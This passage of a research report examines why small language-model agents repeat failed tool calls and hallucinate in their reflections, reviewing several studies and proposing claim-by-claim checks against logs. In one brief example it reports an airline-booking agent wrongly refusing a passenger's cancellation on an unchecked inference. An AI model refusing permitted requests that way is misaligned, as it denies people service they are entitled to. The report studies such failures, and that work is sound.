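Gumaan constructed the mistakes in these calls, and the models had given most of them a low probability beforehand. A mistake that a model is already inclined to make starts with a higher probability, which has less room to rise. The largest model tested also had only 1.7 billion parameters. Within the SmolLM2 family, $G$ weakened from −23.9 nats at 135 million parameters to −13.9 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 38 billion, but leaving out a single model can move that point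 to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan rejects the line as a forecast, so the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model has to be measured.

### Four remedies and their side effects

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5 0.5B choose its own calls, and so make its own mistakes, on 24 tasks with up to six steps each. He compared the usual transcript with four remedies and one combination, using greedy decoding throughout.

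| What the harness does after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and its error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keeps both and tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps both and blocks the exact call during decoding | 42% | 8% | 12% |
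| Uses the description and the block together | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deletes the failed call and its error (clean restart) | 33% | 80% | 67% |

The description comes from the program that ran the tool, not from the model. A typical description is that attempt 1 at `find_contact` failed because of an unrecognised argument name. Replacing the text of the failed call with this description removed 76% of the harmful change in the probability measurements. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the text of the call. The reason for the failure may still help the model find the right call, which is a different problem from avoiding the wrong one.

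The instruction not to repeat did not change the probability of the failed call. In the free runs, repeats fell from 31% to 24%, which could be chance, but the model solved four more tasks, a statistically significant gain that Gumaan does not explain.

An instruction that names the exact text to avoid may work better. *Less Is More* (2026) describes building a mobile app in which a small model proposes words of a given length. Telling the model why the app had rejected a word worked better than asking again without an explanation, but the model often proposed the same word again until the developers added a list of rejected words to the prompt. This is an observation from one app, though such a list is easy to try.

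Blocking exact repeats of a call reduced repetition most clearly, but the model solved no extra tasks. On one task, it had written the same faulty file-saving command five times. With the block in place, it kept the command and added pieces of the error message to it. In addition, about 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a call, which rearranging the transcript does not fix.

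The same file-saving task shows that a model can repeat a call without copying it. When a description replaced the failed call in the context, the model still wrote that call five times. The goal and the list of tools were enough to lead it to the same mistake. Clean restart always has this problem because it restores the context that produced the failure, and greedy decoding then produces the same call. With clean restart, 8 of the 24 runs succeeded and 16 ended in a loop. An agent that gets stuck at its second step makes five failed calls, four of which are repeats, so one would expect a repeat rate of about 80% if every failing agent stayed stuck.

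### Copying the structure of a mistake

Larger models can avoid repeating a wrong answer word for word and still make the same kind of mistake. *Contextual Drag* tested 11 models, all trained to reason at length, on eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model attempted problems with an empty context and again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt, which it had to check before writing its own. The wrong solutions typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points.

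Some of the largest losses came in the Game of 24, where the player must use arithmetic to make 24 from four whole numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for prompts with repeated statements that the draft is wrong.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One wrong draft, labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 7B | 75.4 | 46.0 | 34.8 | 69.4 |
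| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 40.7 | 15.6 | 8.5 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.3 | 32.9 | 23.3 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama 8B | 35.3 | 5.4 | 3.4 | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 | 62.6 |

The label recovered 16 of the 43 points that Qwen3 8B had lost and 23 of the 29 that Nemotron 7B had lost. These models evidently use the information that an attempt failed, whereas it had very little effect on Gumaan's much smaller models. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test, Qwen3 8B even did better with a labelled draft (66.1%) than with no draft (61.7%), perhaps because ruling out one option makes the choice easier.

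In the Game of 24, one can also measure how similar two solutions are by drawing each as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. Changing (7+5)×(3+1), which makes 48, into (7+5)×(3−1), which makes 24, takes one edit. The models' answers were closer to a wrong draft when it was in the prompt than when the context was empty. Together with the loss of accuracy, this suggests that the models were reusing faulty structure. Closeness alone wouldn't suggest this, because a correct answer can be one edit away from a wrong draft, and the prompt allowed models to reuse sound ideas.

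Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about reflection loops. It used problems on which the best open models gave both right and wrong answers, so the losses may be smaller on easy questions. The drafts came from the three strongest open models on each task, so most of the small models were reading another model's mistakes. Wrong drafts can occasionally help. On 16 problems from one mathematics competition, Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 21.9% to 27.0% with two wrong drafts, possibly because they contained useful steps. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so deleting every earlier attempt would also remove that benefit.

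GPT-OSS 20B, which is above the small-model size range, became less accurate with each round of refining its own drafts, while a majority vote over its independent answers became more accurate.

Filtering the draft helped more than asking the model to repair it. To filter, the model first wrote a general plan from the question alone, then kept only the steps of the draft that were correct and fitted the plan. On hard science questions from GPQA, Qwen3 8B scored 47.8% with no draft, 18.8% with the raw draft, 25.2% when it revised the draft first, and 45.3% when it filtered the draft. Filtering takes at least twice the computation, and it only brought this model back to about its score with no draft.

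### Errors that spread without repeating

In a long task, past errors can lower accuracy even when there is no sentence to copy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At each turn the program named a word, and the model had to add the word's number to a running total. An update counted as right if the model added the correct number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong.

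Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the context also reduced accuracy.

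Larger size alone did not stop earlier errors from lowering accuracy. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as errors were added. In thinking mode, in which they reason at length before each answer, the Qwen3 models stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue the pattern in the context. The harness also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, which may have helped. Telling Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

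The resistance of the thinking models seems to contradict *Contextual Drag*, where Qwen3 8B also ran in thinking mode and lost more than half its accuracy in the Game of 24. The results probably differ because the two tasks use earlier answers differently. In the running total, each turn needs one new addition, and Sinha and colleagues saw no references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning. In the *Contextual Drag* experiments, the draft addressed the same problem and the prompt told the model to work through it. Thinking seems to protect a model when it can ignore the history, but a reflection loop is designed to make the model read that history.

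Gemma 3 12B also lasted longer when the harness showed it only the most recent turns. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs. In the button game, deleting old rounds would also delete their payoffs, so the harness would have to keep the payoffs in a table and drop only the model's own text.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in realistic tasks by reading annotated failures of other agents. They estimated that about 48% of failures resembled it in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and about 20% in GAIA, a test of general assistants. These estimates are judgements based on descriptions of the failures, and an agent that never knew what to do would produce similar loops.

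### When a record of failures should help

If failed attempts are so harmful, it may seem odd that keeping them ever works. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, give a mathematical account of the conditions. They treat a solution as a path of $n$ steps with at most $W$ options at each. After a failed attempt, a reflection marks one step as wrong, and the model becomes less likely to take that step again. If $\ell_0$ is the model's original score for a step (its log-probability up to a constant) and reflections have marked the step $k$ times, the new score is

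$$\ell = \ell_0 - \eta k$$

where $\eta$ measures how strongly the model responds to each mark.

It matters a great deal which step the reflection marks. With 20 steps and two options at each, there are about a million paths. Rejecting a wrong first step removes half of them, while rejecting a wrong last step removes only one. Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflection finds the earliest error with probability at least $p_r$, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as

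$$\frac{nW}{p_r\,\eta}\,\log\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the lowest probability the model gives to a correct next step. That is manageable even for long problems, whereas the number of independent attempts can grow exponentially with $n$. If reflection finds only errors in the second half of the path, the chance of a correct first step stays the same for the first $2^{n/2}$ attempts, or about 1,000 in the example. The model might as well start afresh each time.

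The proof assumes that $\eta$ is positive. Gumaan's models behaved as if it were negative, because recording a failed action made them more likely to repeat it. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues show that a reflection that encourages a bad step lowers the chance of success. So a small model can fail to benefit from reflection because its reflections miss the first error, or because a correct reflection has no effect on its next attempt.

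Some evidence suggests that small models can locate errors. Qwen3 4B often identified the exact step where an arithmetic chain or an equation first went wrong, although it sometimes marked a later one. The problems were short and artificial, each with a single planted error, so finding the error was easier than diagnosing a failed plan.

Wolf and colleagues also tracked how the chance of success changed during reasoning. They used two versions of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They cut the models' solutions to AIME problems about every 1,000 tokens and sampled 100 final answers from each point. In solutions that ended correctly, the share of correct answers usually rose toward 100%, with some reversals. In failed solutions, it fluctuated but stayed low. Most self-corrections in successful solutions barely changed the share. Some lowered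 it, and a few raised it sharply, more often in the 7-billion-parameter model.

The rise in successful solutions is partly due to selection, since the researchers chose solutions that ended correctly. The changes at individual self-corrections are more informative and suggest that reflection in small models works in occasional large jumps, which an average over a few problems could easily miss.

### Why clean contexts gave opposite results

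The models in *Contextual Drag* did best with no earlier attempt in the prompt, and Sinha and colleagues' models did better with an error-free history. In Gumaan's runs, restarting from a clean context produced the most repetition. These results are compatible, but the studies tested different questions.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) uses a simple model to argue for clearing the context. An agent must complete $T$ tool calls without a mistake, so its chance of success is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, where $\varepsilon$ is its error rate per call. This rate is $\varepsilon_0$ in a clean context and $\varepsilon_1$ when the context contains a failed attempt. Gumaan reports that $\varepsilon_1$ was about seven times as large as $\varepsilon_0$ in data from software repair. With ten calls and an $\varepsilon_0$ of 2%, a sevenfold increase would cut the chance of success from 82% to 22%.

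That argument treats a clean retry as a new draw. It is one if the software samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 66% of the time. With greedy decoding, three attempts from the same context are the same attempt, and the chance stays at 30%. *Contextual Drag* used sampling, with 16 answers per question, and Gumaan's runs were greedy. (In practice, even sampled retries do worse than this calculation suggests, because the tasks that fail once tend to be the hard ones.)

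The experiments also differ in what counts as a "clean" context. In the running-total experiment, it was a history of correct answers, which gave the model a good pattern to continue. *Contextual Drag* used an empty context, which has no pattern to continue, and tested it on first attempts rather than retries after a failure.

Accuracy and repetition are different outcomes. An agent scores zero whether it fails in six different ways or fails the same way six times. Gumaan's clean restart solved only two fewer tasks than the standard transcript, while repeated calls jumped from 31% to 80%. The instruction not to repeat had the highest success rate but not the lowest repetition.

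Together, the studies suggest that deleting a wrong attempt helps only if something else makes the next attempt different, such as random sampling, a description of the failure, or a new observation. To measure the effect of sampling, Wolf and colleagues counted the failed AIME solutions in which the model kept returning to a line of reasoning it had already rejected. Switching from greedy decoding to nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely tokens, reduced the share of such failures from 83% to 48% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 52% to 38% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

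Greedy decoding can also hide a model's tendency to copy. In Gumaan's comparison of four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.006 to 0.30 for Qwen3 0.6B, yet greedy decoding never reproduced that call exactly. Sampling would reproduce it some of the time. A test for copying should therefore use the same decoding settings as the real loop, with several samples per case if those settings involve randomness.

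### Four histories for the same position

A small experiment is enough for the button game. The harness freezes a set of game positions and prompts the model for the next press from each one, using four versions of the prompt. All four contain the instructions and the same table of payoffs, so the model always has the information it needs.

| Version | What the harness adds |
|---|---|
| No history | Nothing |
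| Neutral history | The earlier presses in order, each followed by "recorded" |
| Own history | The same presses with the reflections this model wrote |
| Another model's history | The same presses with reflections a different model wrote about the same rounds |

The most-pressed button should not be the best one, because otherwise copying and good judgement would lead to the same choice. The position used earlier is suitable because A has the most presses but B gives a higher reward. The harness should also swap the letters between positions so that a general preference for A doesn't look like copying. As a check, Gumaan padded the neutral text to the length of the error message, and copying remained just as strong. The same padding would be useful here, since reflections are much longer than the word "recorded".

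The main outcome is how often the model presses the most-pressed button again. With 100 positions and ten samples from each, one can compare the versions position by position. The test should also record the average payoff of the chosen button, because a change can reduce repetition without improving play. If the model chooses a button without writing a new reflection first, the choice is usually a single token. One can then read that token's probability directly and calculate the copying term as the change from no history to neutral history.

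Suppose the model presses A in 15% of samples with no history, 35% with the neutral history, and about 37% with either set of reflections. The list of presses then accounts for nearly all of the increase, and rewriting the reflections won't help much. The harness should stop showing that list but keep the payoff table. If the model instead presses A about 40% of the time in all four versions, the history isn't causing the repetition, and the model may be misreading the table.

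The result could also be 15% with no history, 17% with the neutral history, 40% with the model's own reflections and 18% with the other model's. Copying the presses can't explain that pattern. The likely cause is something in the model's own reflections, perhaps a false memory that persists from round to round, or the wording "I should press A", which the model can copy. Rerunning the test with the button names removed from the reflections would distinguish between these two causes. If the other model's reflections also raise the figure to 40%, the problem is not specific to the model's own writing, and having a larger model write the reflections may not solve it.

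*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) uses a similar design for tasks where each attempt either passes or fails, with agents that fix bugs in Python programs. Every failed first attempt gets five separate retries, all starting from the original files. One retry uses the unchanged prompt. The other four add a shortened transcript of the failure, a lesson the same model wrote from that transcript, a digest of failing tests and error lines extracted by a program, or both the lesson and the digest. The transcript and the lesson come from the same record, so a difference between those two retries shows the effect of turning the record into a reflection.

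## Checking reflections for invented inputs and facts

If the comparison of four histories suggests that the model's own reflections are the problem, the next step is to check whether they are accurate. Reading them is rarely enough, because an invented payoff looks just like a real one.

### Three kinds of invention

A model can misreport its inputs, for example by writing that A paid 6 when A never paid more than 3. The harness's log is enough to catch this. A model can also misstate the task, for example by writing that the aim is to press every button equally often when the instructions are to collect as many points as possible. Catching this requires comparing the reflection with the instructions. Finally, a model can state something false about the world outside the task, such as a wrong formula or a Python function that doesn't exist. The log and the instructions don't help here, so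 the checker needs to consult a reference work, use a calculator or run the code.

Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAR*, describe a clear case of a rewritten task. They reran Reflexion with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. One exercise asks for a function called `double_the_difference` that adds up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. After a failed attempt, the model wrote in its reflection that the function was supposed to double the difference of the list's elements, and it rewrote the whole program to do that. The second attempt was further from the specification than the first. The model had apparently guessed the task from the function's name, although the original prompt contained the correct description.

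Automatic detectors catch some kinds of invention much better than others. For *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to find hallucinations and sort them into 11 types. The larger model distinguished hallucinated from sound text in 89% of 2,248 test examples. But its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was only 36 out of 100 for misremembered facts and 27 for facts misinterpreted or confused in the text. It often labelled these as sound, which Xu's team attribute mainly to a lack of background knowledge, particularly in smaller models. A small model is therefore poor at checking the outside facts in its own reflections, although comparing a payoff with the log requires no background knowledge.

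### How an invention becomes a premise

An invented claim does more damage once the model reasons from it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The questions were too hard to answer in one step, but both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and gave their explanation afterwards. When the first word was wrong, they went on to make false claims that supported it. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, which multiply to 9685.

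The researchers then asked the same models about each false claim separately, in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models could often recognise their own claims as wrong, and had apparently made them to stay consistent with an answer they had already given. However, every claim in this check was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well.

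Telling the models to reason step by step before answering cut the error rate to 30% or less on all three sets of questions. When GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, its reasoning nearly always included a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. These are old, large models, and the questions were designed to cause errors. But a reflection prompt that asks for the best button before the reasons also makes the model answer before it reasons, and the order is easy to reverse.

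*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often unsupported claims follow one another in long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% of the time in the largest. After an unsupported claim, those rates rose to roughly 80% and 50%, or 1.08 and 1.71 times as high. The smallest model made far more unsupported claims overall, but they depended less on one another. Harder topics could also make unsupported claims cluster, but the pattern remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both supported and unsupported claims. For an 8-billion-parameter model, these figures are a good reason to find the first false claim in a reflection before checking the later ones.

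An agent may treat a false claim in its memory as accurate without checking it, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025). *HaluMem* (2025) tested each stage of memory systems and found that false entries arise and build up while the systems extract and update memories, then spread to their answers.

Deleting a false entry may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent follows a wrong rule, the harness logs the resulting actions, and the agent later derives the same rule from that log. They found associations between earlier and later rules consistent with this cycle, but these don't prove it. Agents that stored only records of past attempts outperformed agents that stored only lessons in seven of nine combinations of model and task. The smallest of the three models had 31 billion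 parameters, so the result may not hold for small ones.

### Sixteen tasks with frozen reflections

*Honest Lying* examined how long false reflections can last. The researchers used public Reflexion logs from 134 tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published, and it had up to 15 trials per task. To find memories that had stopped changing, the researchers defined a Reflection Repetition Rate. For stored reflections $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_n$, it is

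$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\text{number of } r_i \ (i \ge 1) \text{ with } \text{sim}(r_i, r_j) \ge 0.85 \text{ for some } j < i}{n}$$

sim is a standard measure, from 0 to 1, of how much text two strings share. If an agent has written five reflections and two of them nearly repeat earlier ones, the rate is 2/4, or 0.5. The researchers called a memory frozen if its rate was 0.5 or above.

The agent wrote at least one reflection on 50 tasks, and 16 of those tasks had frozen memories. None of the 121 reflections in those memories mentioned the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulator repeated the correct task at the start of every trial.

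The repetition rate doesn't measure whether a reflection is true. A model that correctly wrote "B averages 4.5, so press B" after every round would score 1. The rate also tends to rise with the number of trials, because each new reflection has more earlier ones to match. That probably explains part of the strong correlation (0.81) the researchers found between the rate and the number of trials needed. The rate is a quick way to decide which reflections to read first, but the search for the object's name exposed the false ones. Even that search is a rough test, since a useful reflection about where to look might not name the object.

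To see whether the reflections were causing the failures, the researchers reran the 16 tasks with an empty memory and a limit of ten trials. The agent solved two of them on the first trial, after needing seven and eight trials with its stored reflections. It failed the other 14, so false reflections can't have been the only obstacle.

The researchers then had a program do part of the diagnosis by searching the log for repeated identical actions and for actions to which the simulator had replied "Nothing happens". The harness put this list in the reflection prompt below the task description, with an instruction that the model not invent its own interpretation. The right object now appeared in 134 of 156 reflections (86%), and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. Most of the 22 misses came from a single task about a bar of soap, where the text search had trouble matching "SoapBar".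 Automated checks need to allow for such spelling variations.

Yet removing the false beliefs evidently did little for an agent that couldn't carry out the task. The agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory, and the difference could easily be chance. The empty-memory run is a safer comparison than ordinary Reflexion, because the paper counts none of the 16 tasks as solved under ordinary Reflexion but also lists solving times of 2 to 14 trials for them. The newer gpt-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections under ordinary Reflexion but still solved only two tasks. It sometimes wrote its plans where the simulator expected commands.

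In a smaller test on four HumanEval problems, the average repetition rate was misleading. It fell from 0.59 to 0.44 when the program extracted the failing test and the error message, but the average counts as zero two problems that the model solved at the first attempt, before writing any reflections. On the other two, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

### Facts the model knows but misstates

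A false claim in a reflection doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the fact. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 2,500 mathematics problems. For each wrong answer, a much larger model found the first sentence that made the reasoning go wrong. If that sentence was false in itself, rather than in conflict with the problem or an earlier step, the larger model turned it into a self-contained question, which the small model answered without the surrounding reasoning.

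Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 66.3% of the problems. The failures divided as follows:

| What went wrong | Share of all problems |
|---|---|
| False statement, but a correct answer to the separate question | 22.8% |
| Statement in conflict with the problem or an earlier step | 7.1% |
| False statement, and a wrong answer to the separate question too | 3.8% |

In about two thirds of its failures, the model could supply the fact it had misstated. With a different large model as judge, the share was 59%. Many of these "facts" are simple calculations. In one example, a 4-billion-parameter base model correctly listed the proper divisors of 220 but added them up to 304 instead of 284.

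Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to interference from the surrounding text. Irrelevant text can do harm. When they added unneeded conditions to GSM8K problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1%. But asking the question separately also gives the model a second attempt, which would often correct a random slip even if the context had nothing to do with it.

Slips of this kind seem to be common. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, collected 150 answers to each of 200 questions about past events from ten models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For many questions, the same model gave both right and wrong answers to an identical prompt. One correct answer without the history is therefore weak evidence that the history interfered. Testing for interference requires asking several times both with and without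 the history, then comparing the error rates.

The right answers also tended to resemble one another more than the wrong ones did, so agreement among repeated answers is some evidence of truth. Agreement is less informative once the text contains a false premise. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, or how much repeated answers differ in meaning, and found that it was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, which means the model's repeated answers agreed more after it had already made a false claim.

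Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, studied reflection within long chains of reasoning. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model than the small ones discussed here, about technical standards for the Internet. In one test, each of 863 questions contained three false statements, and the model corrected all three in all five of its answers for only 92 questions. This is a bad sign for reflection loops, where anything the model invented in a stored reflection returns as part of the prompt.

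Chains that ended in false answers contained 7 to 9 explicit reflections on average, compared with 4.4 in chains that ended correctly. Lu's team conclude that reflection reinforces errors. But the false chains were longer, and contained only about 1.5 times as much reflection per claim. The two groups also answered different questions, so some of the extra reflection may only be a sign that the model was struggling.

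In a more directly useful experiment, the researchers corrected a step in the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. The model accepted 72% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of cases ended with the false outcome reversed. It often introduced new errors later in the chain. Early corrections had more effect than later ones.

### Checking a reflection claim by claim

Suppose the six rounds of the button game gave these rewards, in order: A 2, B 5, A 3, C 1, B 4 and A 1. The model then writes: "A gave 6 in round 3, the highest reward so far. B averages 4.5. C has had only one try. I should press A."

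The first step in checking a reflection is to split it into statements that can each be true or false by themselves and compare each one with the log.

| Statement | Evidence in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A paid 6 in round 3 | A paid 3 in round 3 | False |
| That was the highest payoff so far | The highest was 5, from B in round 2 | False, and derived from the 6 |
| B averages 4.5 | (5 + 4) / 2 = 4.5 | True by calculation |
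| C has had only one try | One press, in round 4 | True |
| The model should press A | None, because it is advice | Leave for the check on the final output |

If the reflections have predictable wording, a program can do all of this. Otherwise, a language model can extract each statement as a button, a round and a payoff, and a program can do the comparing. Someone should read a sample of the extractions, because an extraction error looks like an invention in the reflection. *Vestrum* (2026), which develops harnesses for agents, includes a similar check that compares each entry in an agent's notebook with the source text, the original turns and a ledger of actions.

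It is best to record invented claims separately from other faults. *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a grading scheme that requires every action mentioned in a reflection to appear in the log, but it combines this requirement with three other criteria in a single score from 0 to 3. A score of 1 can mean that the reflection contains unsupported content or that it is mostly generic, and these faults need different repairs.

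The second step is to prompt the model for the disputed fact with a question such as "What did A pay in round 3?" The harness runs this prompt ten times with the log alone and ten times with the log and the earlier reflections, using the loop's normal decoding settings. Both versions need the log because it is the only source for the payoff. For a fact about the outside world, such as the formula for an average, one can remove the log as well.

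If the model is right ten times with the log alone and only four times with its reflections added, the reflections are interfering. If it is mostly wrong in both cases, it can't read the log reliably, and a clearer table would help more than better reflections. If it is right in both cases, the 6 may have been a random error, or one the model makes only when it writes a whole reflection. Generating that reflection another 20 times would show how often the 6 reappears.

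The third step is to correct the false claim and see whether the answer changes. The harness cuts the reflection off after its first statement, because otherwise the words "I should press A" would still be there for the model to copy. It then lets the model continue 50 times from the false statement, "A paid 6 in round 3", and 50 times from the corrected one, "A paid 3 in round 3". Any older reflection that repeats the 6 needs the same correction in the second set.

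If the model presses A 40 times in the first set and 10 times in the second, the invention was causing it to choose A. If it presses A about 40 times in both, the invention may have been irrelevant, or the model may have produced a new justification for A after the correction, as often happened in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. Reading a dozen of the continuations should show which.

In this example, removing the invented 6 would leave a second mistake in place. The model chose A for its best single payoff, which is a poor way to collect points when payoffs vary. Even with the 6, A would average only 3, well below B's 4.5. After the correction, B has both the best single payoff and the best average, so the model presses B whether it compares single payoffs or averages. The test should therefore include positions where the best single payoff and the best average belong to different buttons.

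### Where the checks fail

The most common difficulty is a statement that isn't in the log but may still be sound. A program can confirm "B averages 4.5", for example, by calculating the average. "C might pay more on another press" is a reasonable guess that no log could confirm. A simple text search would also flag "if C paid 6, it would be worth another try", although the 6 is hypothetical.

Plausible inferences can also be wrong. In an example from *GRADUS* (2026), an agent handling airline bookings refused a cancellation because it inferred that the passenger had taken a flight whose date had passed. It hadn't checked the flight's recorded status, and the simulated booking contained no flown segment. So the checker needs a third verdict, "not in the log", besides true and false. A statement with this verdict counts as a hallucination until somebody confirms it, unless the reflection marks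 it as a guess.

Claim-by-claim checking also misses omissions. "A paid 3 in round 3, so A can pay well" contains nothing false but leaves out the higher payoffs from B. Listing the facts a useful reflection should mention can catch some of these cases, much as *Honest Lying* searched for the name of the object.

All these checks assume that the log is correct. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) describes a game with two buttons, only one of which pays. After four rounds, the reported results reverse. Either the buttons have swapped, or the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result. More reports from the scorekeeper can't show which happened. That requires a round whose true result can be checked independently.

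Evaluators do make such mistakes. In one question-answering run by Ozer and colleagues, the model correctly answered "Stone Brewing Co.", but the evaluator marked it wrong because it expected exactly "Stone Brewing". The model kept searching for a different brewery in later trials, and on the fifth it ran out of actions without giving an answer. Checking the reflections against the log would not have caught this error, because the log contained the evaluator's wrong verdict. It is worth checking a few of the evaluator's verdicts by hand before blaming the reflections.

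A language model used as the checker can also miss invented values. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with deliberately faulty tools, in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. A payoff of 6 is a plausible wrong value in a game where the real payoffs run from 1 to 5. For payoffs, a few lines of code that compare the stated number with the real one are more reliable.

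## Checking whether the final output follows from the reasoning

A model may correctly write in its reflection that button B is the best choice and then answer A. Finding this mistake requires comparing the reasoning with the answer, because the reflection itself can pass every check against the log.

Two other problems look much like this one, and researchers often discuss all three together.

| What goes wrong | Example from the button game | Test that finds it |
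|---|---|---|
| The output contradicts the reasoning | "B has the best average", then A | Work out the answer from the reasoning alone and compare it with the output |
| The output is right but the reasoning is faulty | "B paid 9 in round 2, so B is best", then B | Check each step of the reasoning against the record |
| The reasoning agrees with the output but didn't produce it | "B has the best average", then B, although the model would have pressed B whatever it wrote | Change the reasoning and see whether the output changes |

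In this report, an output is inconsistent only if it contradicts the reasoning. The false payoff of 9 is a hallucination, although it did no harm. Comparing the reasoning with the output would not detect it, because B follows from the false claim. If the reasoning is true and matches the output but played no part in producing it, detecting the problem takes an experiment, because the log won't show it.

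### Calculating one choice and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, measured contradictions in a game much like the button game. They use the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model works out what to do and then does something else. They told Gemma2 27B to play by the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, a standard method that gives each button $a$ a score:

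$$\text{UCB}(a) = \bar{r}(a) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

Here $\bar{r}(a)$ is the button's average payoff so far, $N(a)$ is the number of times the player has pressed it, $t$ is the number of rounds played, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to uncertainty. The player presses the button with the highest score. After the six rounds of the button game, with $\alpha=2$, B scores 6.4, C scores 3.7 and A scores 3.5. C scores higher than A despite its lower average because the player has pressed it only once. A button that nobody has pressed has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button before it settles on one.

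Schmied's team ran 64 games of 50 rounds each. In each round, the model had to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and choose a button. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button the model scored highest really had the highest score, even if the numbers were a little off. They called an action "optimal" if it had the highest score of all, "greedy" if it had the highest score only among the buttons already tried, and "other" if it was neither.

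The model's reasoning was correct on 90.3% of steps. It reasoned correctly and then took the optimal action on 21.6% of all steps, the greedy action on 58.1% and another action on 10.6%. So when its reasoning was correct, the model acted on it only 24% of the time.

The paper gives several versions of these percentages. The 90.3% is the sum of the individual results, but the main text gives 87% and the appendix 89%. The text also describes 58% as the greedy share among correct rationales, but that is the share of all steps. The share among correct rationales is 64%, as stated in the paper's introduction. The 2025 preprint has the same discrepancies in its text.

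Once the model has tried every button, the greedy action is also the optimal one, and the scoring counts it as optimal. Every action scored as greedy therefore came from a round in which at least one button was still untried. Most of the gap comes from the model giving an untried button an infinite score and then contradicting that score by pressing a button it has already tried.

In an example from the preprint *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and all the others infinity, then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed it. Its explanation was that the untried buttons had high priority but green's score was high enough to justify another try. The finite scores were also inaccurate, since blue should have scored about 1.6 by the model's own formula. This didn't affect the grading, because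 the infinite scores were in the right place.

The action in this example agrees with the sentence just before it, "The button with the highest UCB value is green," but that sentence contradicts the scores above it. Someone who compared only the last line of the reasoning with the output would miss the error.

The researchers tried stronger wording, including explicit instructions to prefer untried buttons and a reminder that an infinite score beats any other, but the results stayed similar. When the harness tried every button at the start of each game, performance improved more than with any other exploration method they tested, and Schmied and colleagues report that Gemma2 27B nearly matched the UCB algorithm. This suggests that the model mainly struggled to try new buttons and could choose reasonably well among those already tried.

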